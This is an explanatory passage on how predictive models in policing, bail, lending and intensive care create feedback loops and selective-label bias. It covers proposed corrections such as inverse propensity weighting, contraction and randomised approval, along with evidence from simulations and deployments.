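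Suppose A gets 90 of 100 daily patrols and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. The officer can expect nine discoveries in A and one in B. The filter keeps a tenth of those in A and nine tenths of those in B, or an average of 0.9 from each. Inverse propensity weighting would keep all ten and divide each district's count by its patrol probability, which gives both districts a weighted count of 10. Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a version of this correction that drops records instead of weighting them. The filter discards 82% of the discoveries in this example, but it doesn't count the incident in B ten times, as weighting does, and the police can use it with software that doesn't accept weights.

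They tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle on the correct split. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split. The simulations assigned each patrol at random, with probabilities proportional to the forecasts. PredPol itself selects the areas with the highest forecasts, so some districts may get no targeted patrols, and a filter cannot restore incidents that nobody discovered.

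Crimes that residents report don't require a patrol, so the filter should apply only to discovered crimes. Reports also weaken the feedback loop. If they carry half the weight, and reported and discovered crimes both reflect true crime rates, the urn model gives Oakland's leading area 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. It is doubtful that reports reflect true rates, because willingness to call the police varies between neighbourhoods and types of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if this assumption is wrong.

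### Bail decisions and lenient judges

A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied how to compare an algorithm with judges when the judges' decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Judges may notice things that the file omits, such as relatives who come to court in support. Released defendants may then be less risky than detained ones with identical files, and weighting by the recorded information cannot correct for that.

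A method called contraction uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 70 of 100. The researcher has the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, then removes the 20 riskiest. Outcomes are known for all 70 who remain, so the researcher can count how many missed court and compare that with the number who did so among the 70 the stricter judge released. Because cases are assigned at random, the two judges' caseloads differ only by chance.

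Contraction needs a lenient judge with many cases, and it can't assess an algorithm that would release any of the ten people whom even this judge detained. It also evaluates a rule without filling in the missing outcomes for training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in some of them where experts consistently make the same decision. This deliberately uses pseudo ground truth, and it's reasonable only if the experts agree because they are right.

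Biased decisions don't always make a model biased in the same direction. Suppose police search 100 people from one group on strong suspicion and find contraband on 30. They search 200 people from another group on weaker suspicion and find it on 36. A model trained on the number of finds will rate the second group as higher risk, while a model trained on the rate of finds per search will rate it as lower risk, at 18% compared with 30% for the first group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) analyses such reversals. The Oakland forecasts used counts, which rise with police attention, so they could amplify the original bias.

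### Loans above a strict threshold

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulated a new bank using real distributions of American credit scores. The bank profits if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. It first lends only to people above some score, trains a model on those borrowers, and then lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%.

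Initial cut-offs of 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, led to practically useless decisions. The model had learned only from people with high scores and had to extrapolate to everyone else. Kilbertus and colleagues sampled 10,000 scores for each cut-off to show that a shortage of data was not the cause. More lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The useless rules approved Black and white applicants at equal rates, as would any rule that approves everyone or no one.

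Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a bank can stay too strict forever. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If a bank lends only to people with scores above 650 and they all repay, there are no errors, and the data can't show that people with a score of 640 would repay too. The proof doesn't cover every method. A model that predicts a smooth curve may lower the threshold by itself, though the bank can't check the model's predictions for people it has never approved.

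The solution is to give every applicant some chance of approval, so that inverse propensity weighting works. The bank can do this without rejecting good applicants at random, for example by approving everyone the model favours and accepting each of the others with a probability that falls as their predicted prospects worsen.

Suppose the bank rejects 10,000 applicants with similar scores each year, and each loan earns 0.3 units if repaid and loses 0.7 if not. As an experiment, the bank approves 5% of them, or 500 loans. If 60% of these borrowers repay, the experiment costs 50 units. If 80% repay, it earns 50, and lending to the whole group would earn 1,000 a year. The risk is less acceptable in criminal justice, where Kilbertus and colleagues say that releasing defendants by a coin flip would be unethical.

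Kilbertus and colleagues tested randomised release policies on records from Broward County, Florida, which show whether people were rearrested within two years of a risk assessment. A strict threshold did slightly better at first, but the randomised policies soon made better decisions and had a higher cumulative score after about 100 of the 200 rounds. They also had smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants. No court used these policies, and the simulation treated the records as complete, although Kilbertus and colleagues think earlier decisions had probably filtered them.

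### Medical alerts that change the outcome

If a model flags a patient as at risk of dying and prompt treatment saves them, the record pairs the warning signs with survival. A model retrained on such records can learn that the signs are less dangerous than they are. In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process using records from 130,000 critical-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston.

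According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity here is the share of surviving patients whom the model does not flag. If it started at 80%, a 39% loss would leave it at about 49%, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 20% to about 51%.

One model can also spoil the data for another. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when a model for kidney injury was already in use. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent a death that would have followed.

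The study used real admissions but simulated the effects of the alerts. The actual loss would depend on how often doctors act on an alert and how well the treatment works. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which predictions influence care, since most proposed corrections need that information.

A drop in accuracy after deployment can be a sign of success. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success. A model can also stay accurate while harming patients, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple case with two kinds of patient. In its example, a hospital stops giving palliative radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst prognosis, even though radiotherapy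 helps these patients most.

The figures below are invented to illustrate both cases, with equal numbers of patients in each group. As with recommenders, AUC measures how well the model ranks cases, and ties count as half.

| Policy | Outcome rates before | Outcome rates after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start treating patients at high risk of a heart attack | High risk 40%, low risk 20% | High risk 20%, low risk 20% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
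| Stop radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours | Survival: slow 60%, fast 40% | Survival: slow 60%, fast 20% | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Using the heart model prevents a third of all heart attacks, after which the model appears to have no predictive value. The tumour model appears to have improved, although using it lowers average survival from 50% to 40%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities match the outcomes before and after deployment has changed nothing, so it is useless for treatment decisions.

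Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prophecy worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. The next model learns from those deaths and predicts 0%. If ECMO improves, the hospital has no data on whether it would now help these patients, because none have received it recently.

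*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. The second approach works only if there are such patients. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, ideally trained on randomised trials. When trained on ordinary records, these models still depend on knowing everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

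A model can also take its own prediction as an input and learn how that prediction affects what happens. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports that this can greatly improve accuracy. But it also reports that the same model can steer people towards different outcomes depending on the decision rule, so someone still has to choose which outcome to aim for.

Repeated retraining need not go wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that it can recover a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's influence on the outcome is much larger. For the transplant patients, however, doctors could not judge whether ECMO works from an accurate forecast of survival without it.

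### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies observed a feedback loop in a running system. The Oakland, lending, bail and intensive-care simulations combined real records with simulated feedback, and the radiotherapy and ECMO examples are hypothetical. There is evidence from actual deployments, but it concerns different questions.

The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders compared their software with human analysts in Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour under both. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the practice it replaced. It doesn't show that either was unbiased, because analysts often rely on the same police data, as Lum and Isaac point out.

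In medicine, *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four deployed systems for 18 to 24 months. The hospitals did not change the models during that time, so any change in the models' behavior came from the conditions of use. For the same reason, the study can't measure the effects of retraining.

Most other deployment studies compare outcomes before and after a model is introduced, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) warns that staffing, patients or treatments may have changed over the same period. Only a few trials have randomised whole wards or hospitals, including one of an early-warning system called CONCERN. Such a trial can show whether using a model helps patients. To measure the feedback loop as well, researchers would have to retrain the model during the trial and compare it with one trained only on patients whose care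 no model had influenced.
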